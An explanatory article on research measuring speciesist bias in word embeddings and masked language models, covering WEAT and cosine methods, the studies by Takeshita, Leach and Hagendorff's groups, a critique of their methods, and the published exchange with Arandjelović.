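# Speciesist bias in word embeddings and masked language models

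## Speciesism, word embeddings and how bias is measured in language models

A speciesist bias in a language model is a pattern in its training text, internal representations or output that disfavours animals, or some animals, because of their species. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they pick up stereotypes along with grammar. In a well-known early example, a word model completed the analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." with "nurse". Between 2021 and 2023, three research groups looked for similar patterns about animals. Masashi Takeshita and colleagues worked at Hokkaido University in Japan, Stefan Leach and colleagues worked at the University of Kent in England, and a third group around Thilo Hagendorff included the philosopher Peter Singer. Between them, they reported that English-language models place pigs, cows and chickens closer to words for dislike,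 low value and use than they place dogs, cats or humans.

### What counts as speciesism

Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, on the model of "racism" and "sexism", and Singer made it popular. In *Defining speciesism*, the philosophers Horta and Albersmeier (2020) define it as the "unjustified comparatively worse consideration or treatment" of beings outside a certain species. Research on language models has since used this definition.

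Worse treatment in this sense need not involve harm. Horta, in *Speciesism*, an introductory essay, describes a vegan who hurts no animal but still holds a speciesist view, donating only to human causes on the ground that we should help our own species first. Speciesism does not require hatred either, since giving less weight to an animal's interests is enough. Horta finds that attitude in many people who feel no hostility to animals. A search for insults is therefore an incomplete way to measure speciesism in language. It will find pejorative associations, such as a link between "pig" and "ugly", but miss instrumental ones, such as a link between "pig" and "bacon", where the animal appears as material and no dislike shows.

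Researchers disagree about whether the definition of speciesism should include the word "unjustified". Horta and Albersmeier want to include it because a purely descriptive definition would break the parallel with racism and sexism. Many psychologists leave it out. In *The moral standing of animals* (2018), Caviola, Everett and Faber study "the assignment of different moral worth based on species membership", which researchers can measure with a questionnaire without deciding whether it is right. Writers also leave the word out by accident. Horta (2010), in *What Is Speciesism?*, wrote of unjustified disadvantageous consideration or treatment, and Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2023), in *Speciesism in everyday language*, cite him for almost the same wording without "unjustified".

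The choice of definition affects what can be argued about. Jaquet (2025) writes in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* that most of the philosophical debate has been about whether speciesism can be justified. Under Horta and Albersmeier's definition, speciesism is unjustified by definition, so the dispute is instead about whether a given preference for humans counts as speciesism. Defenders of the preference usually point to something humans have, such as complex cognitive abilities, or to bonds of sympathy between humans. Horta replies that no such ability or bond belongs to every human and to no other animal (the argument from species overlap). Some humans have simpler cognitive capacities than some animals do, so a criterion strict enough to exclude all animals also excludes those humans. A defender can appeal instead to membership of a species whose members typically have the ability,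 but Horta thinks this assumes the conclusion.

Measurements on a language model cannot settle that argument. They can show that "pig" lies nearer to "hate" than "dog" does, but the claim that this difference is unjustified is a moral premise. A reader who rejects that premise can accept every figure in the studies and still deny that the difference is discrimination.

The term "speciesism" also covers two different comparisons. Anthropocentric speciesism favours humans over other animals. Companion animal speciesism, or pet speciesism, favours animals such as dogs and cats over other animals, including farmed pigs and chickens. Leach and colleagues test the two as separate hypotheses, but much of the literature does not distinguish between them. In *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, Schenk, Agranov and colleagues (2026) warn psychologists of a "jingle fallacy", the mistake of treating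 different things as one because they have the same name. A reader made the same complaint in a January 2021 letter in The Psychologist, *A different kind of speciesism*.

A model could show either pattern without the other. It could place all animals equally far below humans, or place dogs beside humans and pigs well below both. The moral arguments also differ. Ranking humans first because of their intelligence gives no reason to rank dogs above pigs, which would need another justification, perhaps the relationships people have with their pets. The comparisons are also prone to different errors. Words for humans appear near words about jobs, marriages and conversations, so they differ from animal words in many ways unrelated to moral worth. Comparing farmed with companion animals removes much of that problem but introduces another, because "chicken", "lamb" and "turkey" also name foods.

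### How a word becomes a vector

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. The animal studies use embeddings from three programs, Word2Vec (Google, 2013), GloVe (Stanford University, 2014) and fastText, a later relative of Word2Vec that also uses the parts within each word. All three give each word one fixed vector, usually of 50 to 300 numbers, derived from the words that appear near it in the training corpus, the text from which the program learns.

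Leach and colleagues explain the procedure with the sentence "please put the knife on the table". The program removes "knife" and tries to predict it from the words on either side. At the start every word has a random position, so the predictions are bad. After each attempt the program shifts the positions slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more probable, and it repeats this over millions or billions of words. Word2Vec also has a variant called skip-gram, which works the other way round and predicts the neighbours from the word. There the probability that word c appears near word w is

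P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ_k exp(u_k · v_w)

Here v_w is the vector of w, u_c is a second vector used for c as a neighbour, and the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A large dot product means a high probability. In practice, the program avoids computing the full sum by contrasting each true neighbour with a few random words.

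If "slaughtered" often appears near "pig" in the corpus, each occurrence pulls the vector of "pig" a little towards the neighbour vector of "slaughtered". If "cow" also appears near "slaughtered", the vector of "cow" moves the same way, and the two vectors end up close together even if no sentence contains both words.

GloVe reaches a similar result by counting first. It makes a table of how often each word i occurs near each word j in the whole corpus, a number written X_ij, and then looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

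v_i · u_j + b_i + c_j = log X_ij

The terms b_i and c_j account for some words being frequent everywhere. The fitting gives less weight to rare word pairs because their counts are unreliable.

In either case, two vectors are close when their words occur in similar contexts, which does not show that writers hold a particular opinion. The vector for "pig" reflects the word's use in passages about living pigs, pork and greedy men called pigs, without distinguishing between these uses.

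### Cosine similarity and the WEAT

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result runs from 1, for vectors that point the same way, through 0, for vectors at right angles, to -1, for vectors that point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine is just the dot product.

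A single cosine says little, because there is no natural standard for how close "pig" ought to be to "hate". The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, gets round this by comparing. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in 2017, taking as their model a psychological test of mental associations. The WEAT needs two sets of attribute words with opposed meanings, A and B, for instance pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of one word w is

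s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that w lies closer to A than to B. To compare two groups of target words, X and Y, such as companion and farmed animals, the WEAT takes the difference between their average scores and divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the scores of all the target words together:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y

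An invented example with two-number vectors shows the arithmetic. Let "love" be (1, 0), "hate" (0, 1), "pig" (0.6, 0.8) and "dog" (0.8, 0.6). All four vectors have length 1.

| Word | Cosine with "love" | Cosine with "hate" | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pig | 0.6 | 0.8 | -0.2 |
| dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |

So "pig" leans towards "hate" and "dog" towards "love". Yet the cosine between "pig" and "dog" is 0.96, so their vectors point in almost the same direction, and the test measures a small difference between them.

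The example also shows that the effect size d can be large even when the difference in cosine is tiny. With one word in each group, the difference is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so d is 2, the highest value it can take. It would still be 2 if the scores were -0.002 and +0.002. Now add "cat" to the companion group and "cow" to the farmed group, both midway between "love" and "hate" with a score of 0. The group averages become +0.1 and -0.1, the standard deviation about 0.14, and d falls to about 1.4. The effect size therefore measures the difference between the group averages relative to the spread of scores across both groups. Leach and colleagues keep the association score but compare groups with Cohen's d, a standard statistic that divides by the spread inside the groups, so a d of 1 in their results need not equal a d of 1 from the original formula.

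The attribute words matter just as much. Replace "hate" with an invented word for mild dislike at (0.6, 0.8), and "pig" scores -0.4 while "dog" scores -0.16. Now both animals lean to the negative side, although neither of their vectors has moved. The order of the two has survived in this case, which is one reason to trust comparisons between animals more than the sign of any one score. (In real embeddings "love" and "hate" are nowhere near perpendicular either. Opposites fit into the same sentences and so tend to lie close together.)

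Researchers studying gender and race bias could use attribute lists already tried by others. Leach and colleagues knew of no published lists for moral concern or value, so they compiled their own. Each of their results about animals therefore depends partly on the words they chose.

### Models that predict a hidden word

BERT, which Google released in 2018, belongs to a later type, the masked language model. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2021) describe its training in *英語の言語モデルに内在する種差別的バイアスの分析* (roughly, "an analysis of speciesist bias inherent in English language models"), the first of their two papers on animals. The program cuts a passage into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and hides some of them at random. The model predicts each hidden token from everything on both sides of it. BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. RoBERTa, a larger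 successor trained on more text, learned only by predicting hidden tokens.

For each gap, a masked language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 30,000 tokens in BERT. Word2Vec has one vector for "turkey", but BERT computes a new one for each occurrence, so the word can have different representations in a sentence about roasting and a sentence about Ankara. In *Speciesist Language and Nonhuman Animal Bias in English Masked Language Models*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2022) kept "turkey" and "crane" among the animal names but warned that the words' other meanings might still affect the results.

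Masked language models assign probabilities to the words that could fill a blank, so researchers can test them for bias by comparing those probabilities. The raw probabilities mislead because some words are likely in any sentence. The 2021 paper describes a method by Kurita and colleagues that corrects for this. It divides a word's probability in a sentence that contains the attribute by its probability when the attribute is also hidden, then takes the logarithm. In an invented example, a model completing "The ___ is dirty" gives "pig" a probability of 0.02 and "dog" 0.03. When "dirty" is also hidden, it gives "pig" 0.005 and "dog" 0.03. "Dog" is more probable than "pig" in the original sentence, but the presence of "dirty" makes "pig" four times as probable and leaves "dog" unchanged. The association is therefore log 4, about 1.4, for "pig" and 0 for "dog".

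The 2022 paper compares three sources of test sentences. Templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for the animal names, let the researcher change one thing at a time, but they can reveal only the biases that someone thought to write a template for. Sentences from a real corpus are closer to how people write but harder to control. Sentences written individually for the test allow more variety than templates and more control than a corpus, but they cost more to produce.

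The last option is even harder to use for bias against animals. Takeshita and colleagues doubted that they could hire suitable people to compile the material, since most would not object to the word "slaughter" in a sentence about meat. They instead used templates and corpus sentences, and changed the grammar around the animal's name so that they didn't need a fixed list of bad words. Object sentences refer to the animal with "it", "this", "that" or "which", while human sentences use "she", "he" or "who". The researchers recorded which predictions changed between the two.

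### Intrinsic and extrinsic measurement

Cosines, WEAT scores and the probabilities of hidden words are intrinsic measurements, taken directly from a model's representations or word predictions. Extrinsic measurements are used to find bias in the output of a task that people use the model for. The 2021 paper mentions an example from research on gender. Programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to make fewer mistakes when the sentence fits a stereotype, with a woman as the nurse, than when it goes against one, with a woman as the doctor. Researchers can count these mistakes, which give people who rely on the program worse results.

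Takeshita and colleagues chose intrinsic measurement because animals do not use language programs, so a program's performance for animals cannot be compared with its performance for humans. They add that text generation still needs extrinsic tests, because what a program writes about animals can affect beings who never use it. This qualification matters more in 2026, when Word2Vec, GloVe and BERT are old systems and most people use models that write whole answers. Skewed vectors in the older models do not necessarily mean that the newer ones will give skewed answers.

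The literature on bias also distinguishes two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes goods or opportunities unequally, as when a hiring program rejects qualified women. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a harmful way, for instance by stereotyping or demeaning it. The Hokkaido papers study only representational harm. Allocational harm could in principle affect animals too. For example, if the software on a donation website recommended only dog and cat shelters, it would direct money away from farmed animals. Measuring that effect would require donation data, which word vectors don't contain.

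The remaining objection is that animals cannot be insulted by text they will never read. Takeshita and colleagues give three answers of unequal strength. First, they argue that biased output may reinforce prejudice in its readers, who decide how animals live. This is a causal claim, and their evidence for it is an analogy with research on sexist language. Second, they argue that demeaning language about animals is wrong in itself, even if no animal notices. This fits Horta's account of discrimination, in which unjustified contempt is discriminatory even in a person who never gets the chance to act on it, but it will not persuade someone who thinks a wrong requires a victim who is worse off. Third, they argue that embeddings reflect biases in human thought and society, so studying them is a way of studying people. This argument does not depend on a theory of harm. Leach and colleagues, who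 are psychologists, use embeddings this way to examine everyday English.

### Who measured it first

Several of these papers claim to be the first, or nearly the first. The earliest is the Japanese one, which Takeshita and colleagues presented in March 2021 at the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. Its title already uses the term "speciesist bias" (種差別的バイアス), and the paper states that no research on bias against nonhuman animals existed. Nothing in the record of the three groups contradicts that. The paper tested BERT and RoBERTa on only six names, "cow", "cattle", "pig", "chicken", "sheep" and "turkey", all taken from a list of meats, so it could not compare farmed with companion animals. Its definition of speciesism, taken from Singer, also gave no reason to make that comparison. Singer defines speciesism as a bias in favour of one's own species and against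 others, so a human who prefers dogs to pigs is not a speciesist under this definition.

In February 2022, Hagendorff's group released a study of image recognition, recommender systems, word embeddings and text-generating models, and called it the first to describe speciesist bias. The Japanese paper had described this bias eleven months earlier, though Hagendorff and his co-authors may well not have known of it. A narrower claim, that their study was the first survey across several kinds of AI, fits the dates.

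The Hokkaido group's English paper followed in March 2022. It uses 46 animal names instead of six, and Horta and Albersmeier's definition of speciesism instead of Singer's. The introduction to the August 2022 version still says that no similar studies of animals exist, but the review of earlier work names Hagendorff's as a notable exception.

Leach and colleagues submitted *Speciesism in everyday language* on 30 March 2022. It appeared online on 30 July 2022 and in the January 2023 issue of the *British Journal of Social Psychology*. They wrote, more carefully, that there had been "practically no quantitative investigations" of speciesism in everyday language. The qualifier "practically" was accurate, because two other groups were working on related questions in the same months.

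In July 2023, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2023) still wrote in *Speciesist bias in AI*, a reply to a critic, that biases against nonhuman animals "have not been considered" in efforts against bias in AI. This may have been fair to say of the AI industry, but it was out of date for research, since Takeshita's group had measured such biases in 2021 and discussed how to reduce them in 2022.

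## Farmed and companion animals in GloVe and Word2Vec: the study by Hagendorff and colleagues

Hagendorff and colleagues ran three tests on word embeddings. The word-pair test placed the names of animals on scales between opposites such as "cute" and "ugly". The mind test compared "animal" and "human" with words for mental abilities. The adjective test measured how close words for people, farmed animals and other animals lie to a list of favourable adjectives. They concluded that the texts used to train language models devalue animals, especially farmed animals.

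The paper also reports tests of image recognition, the text generator GPT-3 and Delphi, a program that judges moral questions. Hagendorff carried out the empirical work, while Leonie Bossert and Peter Singer wrote the ethical argument. The group later published a revised version of the preprint in the journal *AI and Ethics*, with some results worded differently.

### Animal names between opposites

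The word-pair test used a small version of GloVe, with 50 numbers for each word. The download page for the Stanford NLP Group's *GloVe* gives its training corpus as Wikipedia in 2014 plus Gigaword 5, an archive of news-agency reports. Together they come to about six billion tokens, of which the news archive supplies 4.3 billion. (Hagendorff and colleagues describe the news part as headlines, but the archive holds whole articles.)

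The authors chose 13 animal names. Seven were farmed animals (hog, pig, cow, calf, chicken, goat and sheep), three were companion animals (dog, cat and rabbit), and three were what they call non-companion animals (mouse, parrot and deer). The word pairs included cute/ugly, love/hate, she/it and home/facility. They describe the measurement only as finding where the animals lie in relation to each pair, by cosine similarity. The simplest way to do this for an animal name w and the pair cute/ugly is

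position of w = cos(w, cute) − cos(w, ugly)

which is the WEAT's association score with a single attribute word on each side. A positive value puts the animal nearer to "cute".

Hagendorff and colleagues found that the names of farmed animals were mostly closer to negative words such as "ugly", "primitive" and "hate". Dogs, cats and parrots were closer to "cute" and "love", and also to words that the researchers treat as signs of personhood ("she") or of belonging to a household ("home"). They report the direction of these results in text and plots but give no effect size.

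The preprint and the published version differ on the animals that are neither farmed nor pets. In the preprint, both companion and non-companion species were close to the positive words. The published version says this only of "some non-companion species", which implies that at least one of the three was not close to them. Hagendorff and colleagues also classify the parrot inconsistently, listing it among the non-companion animals but calling it a companion species in the result. In their 2023 reply to a critic, they returned to the unqualified wording. The difference affects the conclusion because, if mice or deer are also closer to the negative words, the contrast is between pets and all other animals, and farming may have little to do with it.

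When each side of a pair is a single word, any peculiarity of that word directly affects the result. In the news archive, "love" can be a tennis score, and because this version of GloVe ignores capital letters, the word also includes mentions of the golfer Davis Love. Animal names can also have other meanings, such as "calf" in a sports report, which is usually the leg muscle, and "mouse" in a technology report, which is the computer device. These uses do not necessarily favour either group of animals, but the test has only three companion names, so one distorted vector can shift the whole comparison.

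Two of the pairs are also hard to interpret. "She" marks sex as well as personhood, and "cow" names a female animal, so "cow" could lie close to "she" without anybody regarding a cow as a person. The pair home/facility partly reflects where animals live, since dogs live in homes and most pigs live in facilities. Hagendorff and colleagues object to that arrangement, but a writer who reports it accurately has not expressed contempt for pigs. Cute/ugly and love/hate come closer to measuring pejorative association.

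The GloVe vectors they used were the smallest of the four sizes in the download. The others have 100, 200 and 300 numbers per word and were trained on the same text. On analogy puzzles, a standard check of quality, GloVe's accuracy improves noticeably up to about 200 numbers. Repeating the test on the larger vectors would have taken minutes and shown whether the result depended on size, but Hagendorff and colleagues do not report doing so. Anyone can now also repeat it with the updated vectors Stanford released in July 2025, which were trained on Wikipedia from 2024 and the same news archive.

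### "Animal" and "human" against words for the mind

The mind test is more directly connected to ethics. Hagendorff and colleagues cite psychological research in which people were more reluctant to harm animals they believed had minds. Denying that an animal has a mind therefore makes it easier to eat it without guilt. Text that left out animals' minds could support this denial.

To look for such a pattern, they measured how close "animal" and "human" are to 13 nouns and 11 adjectives, again in the 50-number GloVe vectors. The nouns were machine, impulse, instincts, drive, interest, senses, mind, emotions, desire, language, communication, reason and cognition. The adjectives were dumb, silly, dull, reckless, stupid, foolish, clever, wise, sensible, intelligent and gifted. They also used the pairs simple/complex and bad/good to see which of these words the corpus associates with sophistication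 or desirability. They report that the training text reflects a high regard for "higher" mental abilities and, even more clearly, a denial that animals have minds. The published version is more strongly worded than the preprint and states that word vectors seem to perpetuate "the false belief that animals do not have minds".

The cosine similarity between "animal" and "mind" cannot show that writers deny that animals have minds. GloVe counts how often words appear near each other, regardless of whether a sentence affirms or denies a link between them. "Animals have minds" and "animals have no minds" both put "animals" near "minds", so a book arguing that animals are mindless would bring "animal" closer to "mind". If the two words are far apart, the more likely reason is that writers seldom discuss them together. This neglect may still matter, because readers who rarely read about animals'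 minds may rarely think about them.

Grammar is another problem, because "human" is very often an adjective and appears in many set phrases, such as "human mind", "human language" and "human emotions". "Animal" also appears in set phrases, including "animal instincts" and "animal feed". Several of the nouns have everyday meanings unconnected with psychology, which would be common in the news archive. For example, "interest" can mean the money a bank pays on savings, and "drive" can mean a journey or a fundraising campaign.

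The test also contains no farmed animal. The cited research on mind denial is about animals that people eat, so testing it would require comparing "pig" with "dog". Because the test uses only the general word "animal", it measures anthropocentric speciesism instead. And with only one word on each side, nobody can tell whether a difference between "animal" and "human" is typical of words for animals and people or specific to these two.

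### Twenty favourable adjectives in Word2Vec

For the adjective test, Hagendorff and colleagues used Word2Vec vectors trained separately on Google News, Wikipedia and Twitter. They compared three groups of six words.

| Group | Words |
|---|---|
| Humans | human, person, individual, child, man, woman |
| Non-farmed animals | dog, cat, dolphin, rabbit, parrot, hamster |
| Farmed animals | cow, pig, chicken, cattle, hog, hen |

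About half of the 20 adjectives describe character or ability, among them "brave", "charming", "confident", "diligent", "friendly", "intelligent", "kind", "likable" and "sensible". Most of the others are general praise, such as "amazing", "fantastic" and "lovely", and the list also contains "free" and "vivid". The score of a group G is its average similarity to the list A:

m(G) = mean of cos(w, a) over all words w in G and all adjectives a in A

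Each group's score is therefore the average of 120 cosines, one for each pairing of its six words with the 20 adjectives. In all three corpora, humans scored highest, followed by non-farmed animals and then farmed animals.

The agreement between the corpora is the best evidence in the embedding part of the paper. News reports, encyclopaedia articles and tweets have different writers and styles, so a peculiarity of one source is unlikely to explain an order that appears in all of them. However, a fault in the word lists could affect the results for every corpus, because Hagendorff and colleagues used the same lists each time.

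The study's most serious fault is that it has no list of unfavourable adjectives. Hagendorff and colleagues say that their 20 words suit animals as well as humans. "Friendly" and "brave" do, but "diligent", "charming" and "confident" mostly describe people. Words for people lie close to words for character in general, including bad character. The invented figures below show the effect this can have.

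| Group | Similarity to favourable adjectives | Similarity to unfavourable adjectives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.30 | 0.32 | -0.02 |
| Farmed animals | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.02 |

In this example, humans are far ahead on the favourable list alone. When the unfavourable list is included, as it would be in a WEAT, humans lean slightly negative and farmed animals slightly positive. Nothing suggests that the real data look like this, but the published test could not detect it if they did. Its finding that humans come first is therefore weak evidence that the corpora associate people with greater worth than animals.

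The gap between farmed and companion animals is more informative, since no list of human virtues fits either group perfectly, but it has the same weakness to a smaller degree. People who live with dogs and cats describe their personalities, including bad ones, while farm reports seldom mention the personality of a hen. A higher score for dogs could mean that writers praise dogs more, or only that they describe dogs more as individuals. Either explanation would interest a critic of speciesism, but only the first would support the study's conclusion that language devalues farmed animals.

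Some of the adjectives also add noise. "Kind" is also a noun, as in "what kind of dog". "Free" appears in "free-range", so the wording on egg boxes would pull "hen" towards a favourable word. "Vivid" describes colours and memories far more often than it describes people or animals.

The groups are uneven too. The six farmed words cover only three species, because "cow" and "cattle", "pig" and "hog", and "chicken" and "hen" are near-synonyms. "Cattle" has no ordinary singular and refers to animals in bulk, so it's hard to use with "charming" or "likable" at all. The six non-farmed words name six different species, nearly all of them popular. Rats, snakes and vultures are not farmed in English-speaking countries on any scale either, and a group made of those would probably have scored much lower. What the test compares is well-liked animals with three farmed species. (Rabbits, which some countries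 raise for meat, appear on the well-liked side.)

### Hand-picked words and missing error estimates

Hagendorff and colleagues chose all these words themselves and do not explain how. This was common in the field. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 much-cited papers on measuring bias. Five of the papers used hand-picked words, and seven reused lists from earlier work. They point out that hand-picking can produce precise lists but depends on researchers to correct for their own prejudices. They found some startling choices, including a published list for "ugliness" that contained "fat", "chubby" and "overweight".

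They also tested how much the choice of word list matters. They took several published lists of words for women and measured how close each list lay to an average of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels, but widely varying results in embeddings trained on reviews of history books and biographies. They found similar variation in vectors trained on Google News, one of the three sources in the adjective test. So two reasonable lists for the same group can produce different measurements of bias in the same vectors.

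A list of farmed species could include "lamb" and "foal" instead of "hog" and "cattle". Hagendorff and his co-authors openly oppose animal farming as it is now practised. That is a reason to want lists that follow a fixed rule, such as the most numerous farmed species in official statistics against the most commonly kept pets, though it doesn't make their lists wrong. Running the test on several such lists would show how much the result depends on the choice of words.

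Hagendorff and colleagues describe no significance test or error estimate for any of the embedding results. The most obvious risk is that a single word produces the gap. For example, if five of the six farmed words had an average cosine of 0.15 with the adjectives, the same as the non-farmed group, and "hog" had 0.03, the farmed average would drop to 0.13, and the chart would show a gap caused entirely by "hog".

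A standard check was available in the permutation test that comes with the WEAT. As Antoniak and Mimno describe it, the researcher shuffles the target words between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. The test can still be used with small groups, though they limit what it can show. In the word-pair test there are 120 ways to choose which three of the ten farmed and companion names count as companions. If the real grouping gave the largest gap of all 120, the probability of that by chance would be 1/120, or about 0.8 per cent. For the six non-farmed and six farmed words in Word2Vec there are 924 possible groupings, so the lowest possible probability is about 0.1 per cent.

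Those figures overstate the strength of the design, because shuffling treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. "Pig" and "hog" tend to have similar vectors because they name the same animal. Counting each species once leaves five farmed and three companion species in the word-pair test, with 56 possible groupings and a lowest possible probability of 1.8 per cent. In the adjective test it leaves three farmed and six non-farmed species, with 84 groupings and a lowest possible probability of 1.2 per cent. Either test could still have reached the usual 5 per cent threshold, but only if nearly every species fell on the expected side. The word-pair test would also need a stricter threshold, because Hagendorff and colleagues tried several pairs and each one adds another chance of a lucky result.

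### Rare words look less positive

How often a word occurs can affect its score, regardless of what people write about the thing it names. The clearest demonstration comes from research on race by van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022). In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, they trained Word2Vec on tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. For each area, they used a WEAT to measure how much closer names typical of Black Americans were to unpleasant words than names typical of white Americans were. The scores at first seemed informative because they correlated at 0.23 with local people's average result on a psychological test of implicit racial bias, and about as strongly with self-reported bias. They were also related to three other measures, including residential segregation, but in the opposite direction from expected, so areas with higher scores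 were less segregated.

When the researchers accounted for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets, relative to white names, the figure for implicit bias fell from 0.23 to 0.06, and none of the five relationships remained statistically significant. The WEAT had mostly been measuring how rare the names were. Van Loon and colleagues' explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to put frequent words near other frequent words. A rare name therefore ends up closer to negative words, even if nobody has written anything bad about people with that name.

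Hagendorff and colleagues report no word frequencies. "Man", "woman", "child" and "person" are far more common in English than any animal name, so frequency alone could help put humans first in the adjective test. Its effect on the gap between companion and farmed animals is less clear. "Dog" is more common than "hog", which would favour the published result, but "hamster" and "parrot" are rarer than "chicken", which would work against it. Matching the words by frequency, or reporting the counts, would show whether frequency affects the results.

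GloVe has a related problem. The Stanford NLP Group notes on its GloVe page that the vectors show long-range trends that follow word frequency and probably have no linguistic cause. The page's writer knows of no embedding method that avoids this problem. Van Loon and colleagues studied only Word2Vec, so it remains an open question how much word frequency distorts positive and negative associations in GloVe.

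Despite these flaws, the study's most credible finding is that farmed animals score lower than other animals. This difference appears in two embedding methods and four sets of vectors, and no single flaw described here would produce it in all of them. Its size and reliability are unknown. The results comparing "animal" with "human", and humans with both groups of animals, are weak evidence because they have too many other explanations.

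### Arandjelović's objections and the reply

A few months after the paper appeared, *AI and Ethics* published a two-page comment by Ognjen Arandjelović, a computer vision researcher who also writes about ethics. Hagendorff and colleagues replied in July 2023. In his remarks on language, Arandjelović raised none of the statistical problems. He accepted that the associations exist but objected to inferring speciesism from them.

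He also accused Hagendorff and colleagues of assuming that any difference in treatment between species is unjust in itself. They answered by quoting their own paper, which says that distinctions between species are not wrong in themselves and that different abilities and interests call for different treatment. They are right about this. They object to treating animals differently when the animals have similar abilities and interests, as they believe pigs and dogs do.

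Arandjelović's comment on the embeddings mixes up two tests, and neither side mentions this. He quotes the result of the adjective test, in which humans come first and farmed animals last, but his examples of the positive terms, "cute", "love" and "personhood", come from the word-pair test in GloVe. None of them is among the 20 adjectives, which include "intelligent", "brave" and "sensible". His argument is strongest for "cute", a word about looks. It is weaker for "intelligent", because many people think that an animal's intelligence affects how much it matters.

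#### Pets were bred to be appealing

Arandjelović points out that humans have bred companion animals for cuteness and affection for millennia. If this has made dogs cuter than pigs on average, then writers who call dogs cute are describing them accurately and need not be prejudiced. He adds that he finds a fluffy poodle cuter than a tarantula but does not value the poodle's experiences more.

Hagendorff and colleagues repeat this argument in their reply but barely answer it. They mainly respond that they and others tested many words besides "cute" and "love", and repeatedly found farmed animals close to negative terms. Other groups did use other words, but the claim is too strong for the study's own embedding tests, because only the word-pair test included both farmed animals and negative terms. The adjective test contained no negative terms, and the mind test contained no farmed animals.

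The breeding argument explains less than Arandjelović suggests. It could account for the position of dogs and cats on cute/ugly, but not for that of dolphins, which nobody bred for their looks, or for the closeness of farmed animals to "hate" and "primitive". Lambs and calves are a further difficulty, since many people find them cute. A researcher could test this argument by comparing wild and farmed animals that people find equally appealing. If the farmed animals still scored lower, breeding and looks could not be the reason. Hagendorff and colleagues did not run such a comparison, so the objection still stands for "cute", but it is much weaker for the other associations.

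Elsewhere in the reply, they argue that explaining how a bias arose does not show that it is harmless, and may even help engineers correct it. They could have answered the point about breeding the same way, by conceding that dogs are cuter and asking whether constantly repeating this fact has bad effects on pigs, and their argument would then depend on those effects.

#### Stereotypes may be accurate and give way to individual knowledge

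The paper also objects to stereotyping, which Arandjelović defends. He argues that stereotypes are generalisations that every learner, human or machine, needs, and that they cause problems only when someone applies them to an individual case they do not fit. He cites a review by Lee Jussim and Nathan Honeycutt, which concludes that most stereotypes researchers have studied are approximately correct, and that even accurate ones have little influence on how people treat an individual once they know something about that individual.

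The accuracy of a stereotype does little to weaken Hagendorff and colleagues' case. They already accept that most of the biases they describe represent the world accurately, since pigs are in fact made into bacon, and they object to how animals are treated as well as to the language. Accuracy is also a strange standard for some associations. Researchers can test whether pigs are intelligent, but no measurement could show that "ugly" or "hate" is correct.

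Their best reply is that "no one knows whether the particular pig" was unusually cute or emotional, so people who eat pork have only the general picture to go on. Even if individual information overrides stereotypes, as Arandjelović's review claims, the people whose choices decide how most farmed animals live never receive any. The reply also cites two studies of how people form impressions of groups to dispute the review's general claim, and adds that structural discrimination persists even where individual information is available. Neither point is needed, because the review's premise depends on individual information, which is missing in the case that matters most.

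#### Being useful is not the same as suffering

Arandjelović also objects to how the study treats instrumental association. Hagendorff and colleagues had worried that asking GPT-3 what animals are "good for" presents them as means to an end. Arandjelović replies that the phrase fails to distinguish between different kinds of use. He regards forced labour as plainly objectionable because it makes animals suffer, but says that shearing a sheep need not hurt it. He says the same about using animals for meat, because a dead animal feels nothing and killing does not inherently cause suffering.

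Hagendorff and colleagues answer that he has treated separate questions as one. A dead animal feels nothing, but the killing may still have been painful, and even a painless death might harm the animal by depriving it of a future. In practice, they argue, animals in the meat industry experience pain, stress and fear before they die. They grant that a farmer could produce wool without harm by keeping sheep in good conditions, shearing them gently and letting them die of old age. Actual wool production is different. They mention mulesing, in which farmers cut skin from around a sheep's anus, often without pain relief, and the shipping of live Australian sheep to the Middle East.

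Hagendorff and colleagues have the stronger argument about the facts of farming, but it rests on evidence about farms, and the word vectors add nothing to it. The vector for "sheep" would be just as close to the one for "wool" if all shearing were gentle. Arandjelović is therefore right on the narrower point that an instrumental association shows only that people use an animal, and that other evidence is needed to decide whether the use wrongs it.

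#### Calling an animal cute does not give it more moral worth

The deepest disagreement is over what a favourable word implies. Arandjelović argues that when one person calls another cute, nobody concludes that the cute person's suffering counts for more. If people did reason that way, their morality would be flawed at its foundations, and speciesism would be only one symptom. He believes such a flaw exists, but he does not think an association with "cute" reveals it.

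In their reply, the authors reject the claim that positive adjectives leave moral worth unchanged, but they largely concede it in the next sentence, where they allow that we may give an ugly naked mole rat the same moral worth as a beautiful caracal, a wild cat with tufted ears. Their main argument is about patterns across groups. If people nearly always apply the word "genius" to white men, no single use insults anyone, but together these uses help sustain discrimination. The authors write that praise for one group may not at first raise its moral standing, but combined with other social patterns it may lead people to presume that the group is morally superior.

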